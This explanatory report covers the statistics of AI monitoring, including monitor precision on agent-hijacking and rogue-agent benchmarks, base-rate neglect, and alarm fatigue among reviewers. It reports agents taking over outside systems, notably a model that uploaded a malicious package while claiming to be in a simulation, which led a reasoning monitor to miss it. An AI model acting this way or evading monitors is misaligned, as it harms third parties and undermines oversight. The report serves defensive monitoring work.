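Statisticians who test thousands of hypotheses at once, such as which of 10,000 genes are linked to a disease, call the expected share of false alarms among the flags the false discovery rate. For a long list, this is one minus precision. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure described earlier limits this rate. The local false discovery rate is the probability that one item is a false alarm, given its exact score. *fdrSAFE* (2024) defines both rates and a third, the tail-end rate, which covers all items that score at least as high as a given one.

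*Covariate powered cross-weighted multiple testing* (2017) shows that the tail-end rate is an average of local rates. In a review queue, this means that the item right at the threshold is more likely to be a false alarm than the average item beyond it, as Bradley Efron's *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model* (2008) explains.

The gap can be very large. The table below splits the 1,080 flags from the running example by p-value. It assumes that the p-values of harmful transcripts follow one of the curves from the derivation above, with 80% of them at or below 0.001.

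| p-value | Harmful flags (expected) | Harmless flags | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 to 0.001 | 5.7 | 900 | 0.6% |
| 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 5.3 | 90 | 5.6% |
| Below 0.00001 | 69.0 | 10 | 87% |
| All flags | 80.0 | 1,000 | 7.4% |

If the queue displayed "7.4%" next to every flag, the number would be correct on average but badly wrong for almost every transcript. About 900 flags are less than a tenth as likely to be harmful as that, and 79 are more than ten times as likely. Few real monitors separate harmful transcripts from harmless ones this cleanly, but any monitor whose higher scores indicate a higher chance of harm will have this problem to some degree.

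*Comment* (2008), a response to Efron's paper, concludes that the local rate, not the p-value, is the fundamental quantity in large-scale testing. *A frequentist local false discovery rate* (2025) gives a reason. If the base rate and both score distributions are known, the local rates are the sharpest calibrated forecasts of which hypotheses are true, meaning that they are as close to 0 or 1 as the data allow. A forecast of 7.4% for every flag is also calibrated, but it doesn't help a reviewer decide which transcript to open first.

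Facts other than the score can also help distinguish flags. *Covariate powered cross-weighted multiple testing* also defines a local rate that depends on other known facts about each item. For a transcript, these might include the team that ran the agent. Two transcripts that score 87 can have very different chances of being harmful if one comes from a team that tests security defences all day and the other from the billing department, because the teams differ in how often their transcripts are harmful and in how their harmless transcripts score.

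Estimating the local rate requires much more information than estimating precision, the list's average. Reviewers can estimate precision by checking a random sample of flags, but to estimate the local rate at a score of 87, they need enough checked flags near 87, including some harmful ones.

### What tests of agent monitors found in 2026

Most published tests of agent monitors use a far higher share of harmful cases than reviewers would encounter. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples across eleven evaluations, and that the share did not vary within any of them.

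Abbasi and colleagues then ran their own tests on AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 synthetic agent runs. In some of these runs, instructions hidden in a tool's output take over the agent. One of their detectors was a simple statistical model. Its inputs were the tools an agent called and features such as the length of the run, but not the text. They set its threshold to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data.

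This detector had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning that it ranked a random attacked run above a random harmless one 88% of the time. On the test data it caught 77% of attacks and flagged 19% of harmless runs. If 2% of runs are attacked, it would raise 203 alerts per 1,000 runs. Only 7.6% of those alerts would be real attacks (the detector's precision), which is 12.2 false alarms for every attack caught. At an attack rate of 0.1%, precision would be 0.4%. The AUROC would be 0.879 at both rates because it doesn't depend on how common attacks are.

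Precision also depended heavily on which harmless runs the test included. The detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless runs but 39% of "hard negatives", harmless runs that are difficult to tell from attacks. With the same detector and a 2% attack rate, precision was 11.7% with only ordinary harmless runs, 7.6% with the benchmark's mixture, and 3.9% with only hard negatives. A company whose staff do a lot of security testing can expect precision nearer the low end of this range.

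Another of their detectors, which counted words, had an AUROC of 0.999 and no false alarms, probably because it had learned how the benchmark's makers generated the data. For example, "2026" appeared in 74% of the harmless training runs and only 5% of the attacked ones. On AgentDojo, the benchmark of hidden instructions that Gao also used, the detector did no better than chance.

Abbasi and colleagues also tested AlignmentCheck, a publicly released monitor that uses a language model to judge, from the user's request and the agent's actions, whether the latest action serves a goal the user didn't set. On AgentDojo, with an open Llama model as the judge, it caught 90% of hijacked runs and flagged 17% of harmless ones, for a precision of 9.6% at a 2% attack rate. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged only 3.8% of harmless runs, and precision rose to 32%. But on AgentDrift, the Claude version flagged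 31% of harmless runs, and its precision was 5.4%. A company therefore can't assume that a monitor will be as precise on one kind of traffic as it was on another.

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests a harder task, predicting whether a run will turn unethical. Its 1,000 paired trajectories cover the same tasks done ethically and unethically, and the monitor sees only the steps before the first openly unethical one. The paper calculates precision as if 8% of cases were unethical. It requires a monitor to miss at most 25% of unethical cases and have a precision of at least 70%, which is fairly lenient, but none of the models tested met both requirements. Google's Gemma3-27B missed only 14% of unethical cases but had a precision of 35%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had a precision of 100% but missed 31%.

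The 8% estimates how often people send chatbots malicious requests. The makers acknowledge that this isn't the rate at which agents misbehave, but use it as the closest available substitute. It is almost certainly far too high for serious misbehaviour. GPT-5.4's perfect precision also wouldn't hold at a realistic base rate. It was tested on at most 1,000 harmless trajectories and raised no false alarms, but its true false-alarm rate could still be 0.3%. With that false-alarm rate and a base rate of 0.01%, its precision would be about 2%.

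In *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging numbers for coding agents. Their language-model judge caught 95.4% of rogue runs and flagged 5.6% of clean ones. From these rates they calculate a precision of 60% at what they call a realistic rogue rate of 8.1%. But 8.1% is the share of rogue runs in their own test set (639 of 7,935), not an estimate of how often agents go rogue in ordinary use. They defend it as conservative because other benchmarks report higher failure rates, but some of those benchmarks, such as AgentHarm, are designed to provoke harmful behaviour.

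The 5.6% false-alarm rate is also uncertain, because it comes from only 6 false alarms in 108 clean runs. Each clean run does the same task as a rogue one, so the clean runs may be harder to judge than ordinary work, and the false-alarm rate on real traffic could be lower.

Felicia and colleagues found that a monitor with 847 pattern-matching rules caught 86% of rogue runs, but over three-quarters of its alerts came before the agent had done anything wrong. These alerts count as correct in the precision figure because the run later turned rogue, but a reviewer who opened one would find a harmless step highlighted and might well dismiss it.

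The last column of the next table shows the precision each monitor would have at the running example's base rate if its detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same. The false-alarm rate for PreAct-Bench is calculated from its published precision and miss rate.

| Monitor | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Precision in the test | Precision at a base rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-use detector (Abbasi and colleagues) | 77% | 19% | 7.6% (at 2%) | 0.04% |
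| AlignmentCheck with Llama, on AgentDojo (Abbasi and colleagues) | 90% | 17% | 9.6% (at 2%) | 0.05% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude, on AgentDojo (Abbasi and colleagues) | 88% | 3.8% | 32% (at 2%) | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-30B without reasoning (*PreAct-Bench*) | 73% | 0.8% | 89% (at 8%) | 0.9% |
| Language-model judge (Felicia and colleagues) | 95% | 5.6% | 60% (at 8.1%) | 0.2% |

Every precision in the last column is below 1%, even for the two monitors that were right most of the time in their own tests. Companies can do better. Anthropic's monitors flag one or two transcripts in a thousand, so their false-alarm rate can't be much above 0.2%, about a twentieth of the rate for AlignmentCheck with Claude. Part of the difference is probably due to stricter thresholds and to ordinary traffic having fewer tricky cases than a benchmark.

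### Four incidents in 481 million transcripts

The base rate was extremely low in Anthropic's search of roughly 481 million transcripts, described earlier. The transcripts included security tests, training environments and logs of agents working under other agents. The first stage passed 9.2 million to Claude, and the search found the four known break-ins and no others of similar or worse severity.

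The four incidents consisted of seven runs, because one model attacked the same target in four runs. If each run counts as one transcript, the base rate was 1 in 69 million. The first stage kept 1.9% of all transcripts and all seven harmful ones, so its likelihood ratio was about 52. Among the transcripts it kept, 1 in 1.3 million was harmful.

The first stage looked for signs of internet access, not for harm, so a harmless transcript containing a web address was a correct result. The other 9.2 million transcripts therefore weren't false alarms in the usual sense, even though the precision looks very low. The stage worked because a model needs internet access to break into an outside company's systems remotely, and scanning for addresses takes much less compute than having Claude read 481 million transcripts. It would be no use for finding an agent that sabotaged files on its own machine.

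The system relied almost entirely on its second stage to recognise harm. If Claude had wrongly flagged 0.1% of what it read, people would have had to check about 9,200 false alarms along with the seven real cases. For more than half of its flags to be right, Claude's false-alarm rate would have to be below one in 1.3 million.

The search is weaker evidence about missed cases. Anthropic could check the search's detection rate only against the four incidents it already knew about. The search found all four, but that result is statistically consistent with a method that misses up to half of such incidents. The known incidents may also be easier to find than unknown ones, since earlier searches had already found them.

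Anthropic tested newer monitors, which read a model's reasoning, on three of the incidents. They caught two but would have missed the one in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to classify its actions as causing no real harm. The large search caught this incident, but it might miss a similar one with more convincing reasoning.

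The base rate also depends on which transcripts the company counts. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts from security tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three of the incidents, or one per 47,000 transcripts. The larger search found one per 120 million, a rate about 2,500 times lower, mostly because it added hundreds of millions of transcripts in which this kind of incident was very unlikely. For a flag from a security test with a possible internet connection, the first rate is much closer to the right starting point, although it is too low if the scan missed incidents. Anthropic later discovered that the first scan had overlooked a set of transcripts with internet access, which included the fourth incident.

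## Do people misread these numbers, and does wording help?

A reviewer who knows the base rate, the detection rate and the false-alarm rate can calculate a monitor's precision with simple arithmetic. Since the 1970s, psychologists and doctors have given people the same problem, usually framed as a question about a medical test, and most participants get it badly wrong. They judge by the test's accuracy and give little or no weight to how rare the disease is. Psychologists call this error base-rate neglect.

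### Doctors and positive tests

In 1978 Casscells and colleagues asked 60 doctors and medical students at Harvard's teaching hospitals about a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test for it with a false positive rate of 5%. They asked how likely it is that someone who tests positive has the disease. The answer is about 2%, because among 1,000 people there will be about 50 false positives and at most one true positive. Only 11 of the 60 gave that answer, and the most common answer was 95%.

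According to Science News' *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math*, Harvard researchers asked the same question again in a study published in 2014, and 14 of 61 participants got it right. The most common answer was still 95%.

Confusion over terms may explain part of this. A doctor who takes "a false positive rate of 5%" to mean that 5% of positive results are false will conclude that a patient who tests positive has a 95% chance of having the disease. In an early survey of 281 medical students and doctors, participants often disagreed about what "false positive rate" means. A reviewer who sees "False-alarm rate: 0.1%" beside a flag could make the same mistake.

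Physicians overestimated the chance of cancer in David Eddy's 1982 mammography problem, and vocabulary can't explain their error. In the problem, about 1% of women who attend a routine screening at age forty have breast cancer. A mammogram is positive for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of women without it, so a woman with a positive result has a 7.8% chance of having cancer. Eddy reported that 95 out of 100 physicians put the chance between 70% and 80%, as Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) recount in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*. The physicians seem to have started with the detection rate and lowered it slightly.

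The most convincing experiment varied the base rate. In *Does prevalence matter to physicians in estimating post-test probability of disease?*, Agoritsas, Courvoisier and colleagues (2011) described a very accurate screening test to 1,361 doctors, with 99% detection and a 1% false positive rate. They randomly assigned each doctor to read that the disease affected 1%, 2%, 10%, 25% or 95% of people, or to read no base rate. In every group, between 67% and 82% of the doctors chose "95 to 99.9%" as the chance that a person who tested positive had the disease. That is correct at a base rate of 25%, but at 1% half of all positive results are false. Most of the doctors who had no base rate gave the same answer, although they had too little information to calculate one. After allowing for lucky guesses, Agoritsas and colleagues estimate that 9% of the doctors knew how to work out the answer, and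 they found that clinical experience made no difference.

People are often confident in these wrong answers. Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026), in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, gave eight such problems to 30 physicians and 56 students and asked how certain they were of each answer. Depending on the problem, 65% to 93% of participants answered wrongly. On a scale from −4 (wrong and completely certain) to +4 (right and completely certain), the average score was −0.73. Physicians did not do significantly better than students. Specialists and senior doctors did better than residents, but those groups had only 19 and 11 people. This confidence is worrying for a review queue because a reviewer who feels sure of the answer has little reason to ask for the base rate.

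### P-values and the people who use them

Researchers who work with p-values misread them too. Haller and Krauss (2002), in *Misinterpretations of Significance*, described an experiment with a p-value of 0.01 to people in German psychology departments and asked which of six statements followed from it, though none of the statements did. All 44 students accepted at least one, and so did 90% of the 39 academics who didn't teach statistics and 80% of the 30 who did.

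The statistics teachers' most common mistake, made by almost three-quarters of them, was to think that people who reject the null hypothesis know the probability that they are wrong. A reviewer who made the same mistake would think that escalating a flag with a p-value of 0.001 or less carries at most a one-in-a-thousand risk of a false alarm. In the example of a million transcripts, the risk is about 93%.

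Haller and Krauss took their six statements from Oakes, who tried them on 70 academic psychologists in 1986. Those psychologists accepted 2.5 of the six on average. Adding the correct interpretation to the list barely helped, since participants endorsed it in only about 11% of cases.

Doctors do no better. *Significance testing as perverse probabilistic reasoning* (Westover, Westover and Bianchi, 2011) surveyed 246 physicians on what a significant result in a drug trial shows. About 6% chose "none of the above", the only answer the paper counts as correct. The most common answer, chosen by 36%, was that the null hypothesis is probably false and the alternative probably true.

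This marking is a little harsh, because if half the drugs that reach a trial work, most significant results are real, and a doctor who assumes so will usually be right. The same assumption about flagged AI transcripts fails because harmful transcripts are much rarer than working drugs. A reviewer with scientific training may therefore wrongly assume that most alerts are real, since a similar assumption worked well enough in the laboratory.

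### A match in court

Lawyers call this mistake the prosecutor's fallacy. Suppose a suspect's hair matches a hair from the crime scene, and 1 person in 1,000 would match by chance. This figure, which forensic scientists call the random-match probability, closely resembles a p-value because it is the probability of a match if the suspect is innocent. A juror who mistakes it for the probability that the suspect is innocent will be 99.9% sure of guilt. But in a city of a million people, about 1,000 innocent people would match, so if the jury knows nothing else, the odds are about 1,000 to 1 against guilt.

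William Thompson and Edward Schumann named the fallacy in 1987. They also described an opposite error, the defence attorney's fallacy, in which a juror dismisses the match as worthless because so many other people would match too. But the match has narrowed a million possible culprits to about 1,000, and other evidence may identify the culprit among them. Reviewers who hear that 93% of flags are false alarms could easily make this second error and decide that a flag means nothing, although it has raised the chance of harm from 0.01% to 7.4%.

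Thompson and Schumann tested two wordings on students, who read about a robbery suspect whose hair matched the robber's. One version gave a 2% chance that an innocent suspect's hair would match, and about 22% of the students who read it committed the prosecutor's fallacy. The other version gave the share of people with such hair as 2%, or about 20,000 people in a city of a million, and only about 4% of the students who read it committed the fallacy.

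Many forensic scientists now report likelihood ratios instead, but jurors struggle with those as well. Thompson and Newman (2015) gave 541 people recruited online a mock case with either DNA or shoeprint evidence. Stronger DNA evidence led to more guilty verdicts however the expert expressed it. For shoeprints, the strength of the evidence had a detectable effect on verdicts only when the expert gave a random-match probability, not a likelihood ratio or a verbal label based on one.

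Martire and colleagues (2013) found another problem, the weak evidence effect. When an expert described evidence as giving weak support for guilt, some people took it as a sign of innocence. An alert labelled "weak evidence of harm" could make a reviewer less suspicious than no alert at all.

The results from medicine are mixed. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* cites one experiment in which 8% of doctors' estimates were right when the doctors saw a test's detection rate and its rate of correct negative results, 34% when they saw likelihood ratios, and 73% when they saw a graph. It also cites an experiment that found no significant difference between showing doctors likelihood ratios and showing them the two rates.

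### Counting cases instead

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage suspected that percentages caused much of the trouble, so they rewrote the mammography problem as counts. Of 1,000 women, 10 have breast cancer. Eight of those 10 have a positive mammogram, and so do 95 of the other 990. So 8 of the 103 women with a positive mammogram have cancer.

Counts like these are natural frequencies. They all come from the same 1,000 women, so the base rate is already built into the 8 and the 95, and the reader can forget about it. The arithmetic shrinks to one addition and one division:

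$$P(\text{cancer} \mid \text{positive}) = \frac{8}{8 + 95} \approx 7.8\%$$

Sixty students at the University of Salzburg worked through 15 problems of this kind and wrote down their reasoning. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage marked an answer correct only if both the result and the method were right, but allowed slips in the final division. Students solved 16% of the problems with percentages and 46% with counts. On the percentage problems, 23% of answers were the detection rate or a number within a few points of it. That error fell to 12% of answers on the problems with counts.

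Some students saw a shorter version with only the two numbers needed for the answer. For mammography, these are the 103 women with a positive result and the 8 of them who have cancer. The students still solved only 50% of these problems, so an alert should show the finished answer rather than leave reviewers to calculate it.

Expressing a rate as a count does not by itself make it a natural frequency. "The monitor flags 80 of every 100 harmful transcripts and 1 of every 1,000 harmless ones" uses whole numbers, but the two counts come from different groups, and the reader still has to factor in the base rate. In a smaller study with 15 students, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage found that the students did no better with percentages described as shares of a group than with percentages described as probabilities.

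Later experiments confirmed the benefit, but with much lower success rates. *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016) combined 90 effects from 30 papers. In the full meta-analysis, published in 2017, average success was 4% with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies (counts), so about three-quarters of people still answered incorrectly when given counts.

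In *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018) gave two problems each to 180 students, most of whom were training to teach mathematics. When a problem used counts, 49% of the students turned them back into probabilities and tried to use the formula they had learned at school. Only 9% of those answers were correct, compared with 61% when students kept the counts. The students chose their own method, so the gap may exist because better reasoners saw that counts were easier. Still, a reviewer trained in statistics might well convert the counts in a clear alert back into probabilities.

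Natural frequencies help some groups more than others. *Communicating study results to our patients* cites an experiment in which 1 of 24 physicians was right with probabilities and 16 of 24 with natural frequencies. In *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers*, correct answers rose from 20% to 39%. Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, found among 342 college students that natural frequencies mainly helped those who were already good with numbers. Reviewers at an AI company are probably better with numbers than the public, but a company that hires outside contractors to read flags shouldn't assume this about them.

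In all these experiments, people had to calculate something. Cochrane's *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information* comes closer to testing whether people understand a risk that somebody else has calculated. It reviews 35 studies of how health professionals and consumers understand risks. For diagnostic and screening tests, people understood natural frequencies better than percentages by 0.69 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who saw natural frequencies did better than about three-quarters of those who saw percentages. Cochrane rates the evidence as moderate in quality, and the review's search for studies ended in 2007. None of the comparisons measured what people went on to do.

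### Why counts help, and what experience teaches

Psychologists disagree about why counts are easier to understand than percentages. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage think the mind evolved to handle counts, because for most of human history people met events one at a time and remembered roughly how often each kind occurred. Percentages became common only in the 19th century. Their critics think counts help because they let the reader see one group inside another, such as the women with cancer among all the women with positive mammograms. If the critics are right, anything that shows the smaller group inside the larger one should help, even when the numbers are percentages.

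*Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026) reviews evidence that mostly favours the critics. In the 2017 meta-analysis, adding a visual aid to a percentage problem raised success from 4% to 26%, about the same as counts without one. Counts with a visual aid reached 47%. In one training experiment, students taught with diagrams improved about equally whether the wording used frequencies or chances. Advanced medical students who saw a problem's full structure in a diagram solved 70% to 73% of problems stated as probabilities and 80% of those stated as counts.

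Gigerenzer and Hoffrage reply that nested sets were part of their account from the beginning, which makes the two explanations hard to separate. Fenwick and colleagues don't choose between them. They treat counts and diagrams as aids for beginners, and point out that people with enough mathematical training can manage without either. For a review queue, both explanations lead to nearly the same display, a picture of the 1,080 flags with the 80 harmful ones marked.

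The two explanations differ more on what reviewers will learn by themselves. If the mind naturally tallies events, a reviewer who has read hundreds of flags should have a fair sense of how many are harmful without seeing any statistics. If people need to see the sets of cases laid out, someone has to draw them, and reading hundreds of flags won't make the next one easier to judge.

In a 1996 review, the psychologist Jonathan Koehler argued that the literature had exaggerated base-rate neglect. He said people often use base rates, especially ones learned from direct experience, but laboratory problems state them in a single sentence. *Bayesian reasoning in residents' preliminary diagnoses* similarly objects that most of the experiments resemble algebra word problems. Koehler also argued that ignoring a stated base rate can be sensible if it comes from the wrong group, such as a company-wide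 rate applied to security tests.

Observations of working doctors partly support Koehler. In *Pretest expectations strongly influence interpretation of abnormal laboratory results and further management*, physicians who thought a disease unlikely before the test tended to read an abnormal result as normal and do nothing further. They were using base rates, and were probably right most of the time. But practitioners' base rates can be wrong. *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* found that resident physicians, attending physicians and nurse practitioners all overestimated the probability of disease, even before any test, despite years of seeing patients.

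Reviewers of AI transcripts have two further handicaps, the first being that harmful cases can be rare. In the earlier table of flags sorted by p-value, about 0.6% of those just inside the threshold were harmful. A reviewer who reads 100 of these will more likely than not find no harmful cases, and has about a one in six chance of finding none in 300. That reviewer could easily conclude that such flags are never harmful, and repeated false alarms also affect attention. Reviewers would learn much more from experience with the queue as a whole, where about seven flags in 100 (7.4%) are harmful.

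Reviewers also lack feedback. A doctor who sends a patient home may see that patient return, but a reviewer who dismisses a harmful transcript may never hear of it again and will remember it as another false alarm. Reviewers can learn a base rate from experience only if someone tells them how their cases turned out.

Training is a partial alternative. Fenwick and colleagues describe a one-hour tutorial for medical students, almost none of whom could solve such problems beforehand. Two months later, 47% of those taught to draw trees of counts found the correct answer, compared with 16% of those taught the formula. In an older experiment, accuracy among students taught the formula fell from about 60% to about 20% after five weeks, but stayed near 70% if they expected a reward for remembering. It seems reasonable to ask new reviewers to spend an hour drawing trees, though about half would need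 a reminder within two months if they did as well as the medical students.

### One alert in four wordings

The table uses the example of a million transcripts to show the very different numbers that can accompany the same flag. In every row, the chance that the flagged transcript is harmful is 7.4%.

| Wording | What the alert might say | Likely misreading |
|---|---|---|
| P-value | "Only 1 in 1,000 harmless transcripts scores high enough to raise a flag (p ≤ 0.001)." | There is a 0.1% chance that this transcript is harmless. |
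| Conditional probabilities | "The monitor flags 80% of harmful transcripts and 0.1% of harmless ones." | There is an 80% chance that this transcript is harmful. |
| Likelihood ratio | "The monitor is 800 times as likely to flag a harmful transcript as a harmless one." | The odds are 800 to 1 that this transcript is harmful. |
| Natural frequency | "Of the last 1,080 flags like this one, 80 were harmful." | Every flag in the queue has the same 7.4% chance, whatever its score. |

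Only the natural frequency contains the answer, because the other three wordings leave out the base rate. The experiments with doctors suggest that most readers wouldn't notice the omission. Agoritsas and colleagues' participants were willing to answer without a base rate.

The likelihood ratio may also sound more alarming than it should, because it is a relative number. Cochrane found that people who read that a treatment halves a risk were more persuaded than people who read the same effect described as a fall from 10% to 5%, though they understood it no better. "800 times as likely" could affect a reviewer the same way. A likelihood ratio is still useful to whoever designs the queue, who should have a base rate to multiply it by.

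As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested these wordings on people who review AI transcripts. The likely misreadings in the table come from studies of doctors, students, psychologists and mock jurors, most of whom answered a few questions on paper about an imaginary case. A reviewer can also read the transcript, which may be enough to judge the flag even if they misread the number. Misreading probably does the most harm when someone is choosing which flags to open, or when the transcript is too long or too technical to judge with confidence.

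A natural frequency also shows how much evidence lies behind it, an advantage Gigerenzer and Hoffrage mention only briefly. "8 of 108" and "80 of 1,080" both come to 7.4%, but the first is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 14%, and the second with about 6% to 9%. These ranges apply only if people checked those flags. If an engineer calculated the 80 from a benchmark's detection rate and a guessed base rate, "of the last 1,080 flags" would be false, and the reviewer would trust the number far too much.

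## What do repeated false alarms do to reviewers?

Most of the people in those experiments answered a few questions once, but a reviewer of AI transcripts reads flags week after week. In the example of a million transcripts, 93% of the flags are false alarms. Hospitals have long dealt with alarms this unreliable. Staff who face too many alarms respond slowly or stop responding, a problem known as alarm fatigue.

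Alert fatigue covers at least four problems. Overload means that reviewers have more flags than they have time to read. The cry-wolf effect means that reviewers who have seen many false alarms trust the next alarm less and take it less seriously. Probability matching means that reviewers respond to about the same share of alarms as are true, for example opening one flag in ten because one in ten is harmful. The low-prevalence effect means that reviewers tend to miss a rare target even while looking for it. A company that confuses these problems may pay for the wrong remedy. For example, hiring more reviewers relieves overload, but 93% of the flags the new reviewers see will still be false alarms.

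### Alarms in intensive care

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five intensive care units for 31 days. The monitors raised 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent messages on a screen, but there were still 187 audible alarms per bed per day. Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms about abnormal heart rhythms against the patients' recordings and found that 88.8% were false, a precision of about 11%. This is slightly better than the 7.4% in the running example.

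True alarms could be useless too. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment. Similarly, an AI monitor can correctly flag an agent for deleting a branch of a code repository that nobody needed. A company that counts such flags as successes will overstate its monitor's precision, because they required no intervention.

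These figures describe the alarms but don't show how nurses responded to them. Much of the concern about alarm fatigue comes from individual deaths. In a case reported in the news in 2010, several low-heart-rate alarms went off before a patient's cardiac arrest, and nobody working on the unit recalled hearing them. Government investigators concluded that alarm fatigue contributed to the death.

Systematic evidence is harder to find. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* (2023) notes that researchers don't know how closely the number of alarms is related to fatigue and don't agree on how to measure fatigue. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* (2025) surveyed 70 German nurses and found that those who worked more than eight days a month did not report significantly more fatigue than those who worked less.

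Christopher Bonafide and colleagues filmed nurses at a children's hospital and reported in 2015 that they responded more slowly to an alarm when they had recently received more alarms that needed no action. But a nurse with many recent alarms was probably also busier, so the delay could come from overload as well as from lost trust.

A slow response can also be the right one. *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* found that in a newborn intensive care unit, nurses were already in the room for 35% of critical alarms, and their own work with the baby had probably set off many of these. A nurse who ignores such an alarm isn't necessarily tired of alarms.

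The noise and the interruptions don't carry over to AI review, because a flag waits silently in a queue. The low precision does.

### More alerts and fewer responses

Written reminders in a patient's electronic record resemble flags more than bedside alarms do. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017), Ancker, Edwards and colleagues studied 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York over three and a half years. The clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders, such as notices that a patient was due for a vaccine, and about 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

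Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations for these low acceptance rates. If clinicians were overloaded, they should accept a smaller share of reminders when they received more per visit, or more uninformative ones. If they became desensitised, they should accept each new reminder often at first and less often over time.

The data fitted the overload explanation better. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per visit. They were also 10% less likely to accept it for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of repeats, reminders that the same clinician had already seen about the same patient that year. The number of patients a clinician saw in a year made no difference. Acceptance peaked early and then declined for only one of six new reminders. That reminder was for flu vaccination in older patients, many of whom had probably been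 vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season.

Limited time alone could explain most of the 30% drop. The median clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit. If a clinician has time to act on only one reminder per visit, a rise from 3.2 to 4.2 reminders lowers the acceptance rate from 31% to 24%, a drop of about a quarter. Similarly, Anthropic's reviewers may read a smaller share of flags than they did in February 2026 because there are more flags, even if they trust the monitor as much as before.

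When clinicians overrode a reminder the first time, they overrode later copies 88% of the time, compared with 52% when they accepted the first one. For drug warnings, the figures were 99.9% and 58%. Nobody checked whether the overrides were correct, so clinicians may have been right each time or may have kept repeating a mistake. An AI agent that works for hours can set off the same monitor many times, and a reviewer who wrongly dismisses the first flag may well dismiss the rest.

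Other studies give mixed evidence for both explanations. Ancker and colleagues cite a trial in which clinicians' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks, which looks like desensitisation. They also cite an influential review of drug alerts that found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode.

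### When ignoring an alarm is sensible

*Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) reports a laboratory experiment in which alarms interrupted 138 students during a demanding task. The alarms were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students roughly matched their response rate to the alarm's reliability. The other 10% responded to all the alarms or to none.

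Matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 25% of alarms are true and a student responds to a random 25% of them, the student will be right 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75 = 62.5% of the time. A student who ignored every alarm would be right 75% of the time but would miss every real emergency.

The better choice depends on what each mistake costs. For an alarm with precision p, responding is worthwhile if

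$$p \times \text{cost of a miss} > (1 - p) \times \text{cost of a false alarm}$$

If ignoring a true alarm is as bad as responding to a false one, people should respond only when more than half of the alarms are true. At the running example's precision of 7.4%, reading a flag is worthwhile if missing a harmful case is more than 12.5 times as bad as reading a harmless flag. Missing serious sabotage is surely that bad, if reading the transcript would reveal it, but missing a deleted branch that someone can restore in a minute may not be.

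In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) tested how much being able to check an alarm affects people's responses to it. In four experiments, 256 students did arithmetic while running a simulated chemical plant, where an alarm warned of faulty containers. The alarm's precision was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, and the students knew its error rates. They gained as many points for a right decision as they lost for a wrong one.

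In the first experiment, the students had no way to check an alarm. Of the 35 students whose alarms had a precision of 50% or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of the alarms, another 16 responded to some and ignored others, and three responded to nearly all. The average response rates looked like probability matching partly because they combined students who ignored almost everything with students who didn't. Ignoring alarms also left more time for the arithmetic. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, found a similar tradeoff among student pilots, who complied less with an alerting system prone to false alarms and did better on a simulated flying task.

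In the second experiment, the students could check the evidence behind each alarm, which took about eight seconds. With this option, they almost never ignored alarms. Even at a precision of 10%, no student ignored more than 90% of the alarms, and 98% of decisions about alarms were correct. At a precision of 70%, only 82% were correct, because students more often acted on the alarm without checking it. Checking left less time for arithmetic, and students with low-precision alarms completed about a fifth fewer problems than those in the first experiment.

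Raising the time for a check to about 14 seconds had little effect, but adding a third task overloaded the students and brought back the cry-wolf effect. Students whose alarms had a precision of 10% now ignored most of them, and three of the 12 ignored more than 90%.

This is probably the most useful laboratory result for AI review, because a reviewer can usually check a flag by opening the transcript. It suggests that reviewers with enough time will check even very unreliable flags. But the students' check took seconds and always gave the right answer, while reading a long transcript can take much longer and still leave the reviewer unsure. The students also worked for less than half an hour after training, not for months.

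A field study of air traffic control is consistent with this. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 497 alerts from software that warns controllers when two aircraft may come too close, and 47% of them were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to ignore them, and the aircraft they handled came too close no more often. Controllers often acted before the alert went off.

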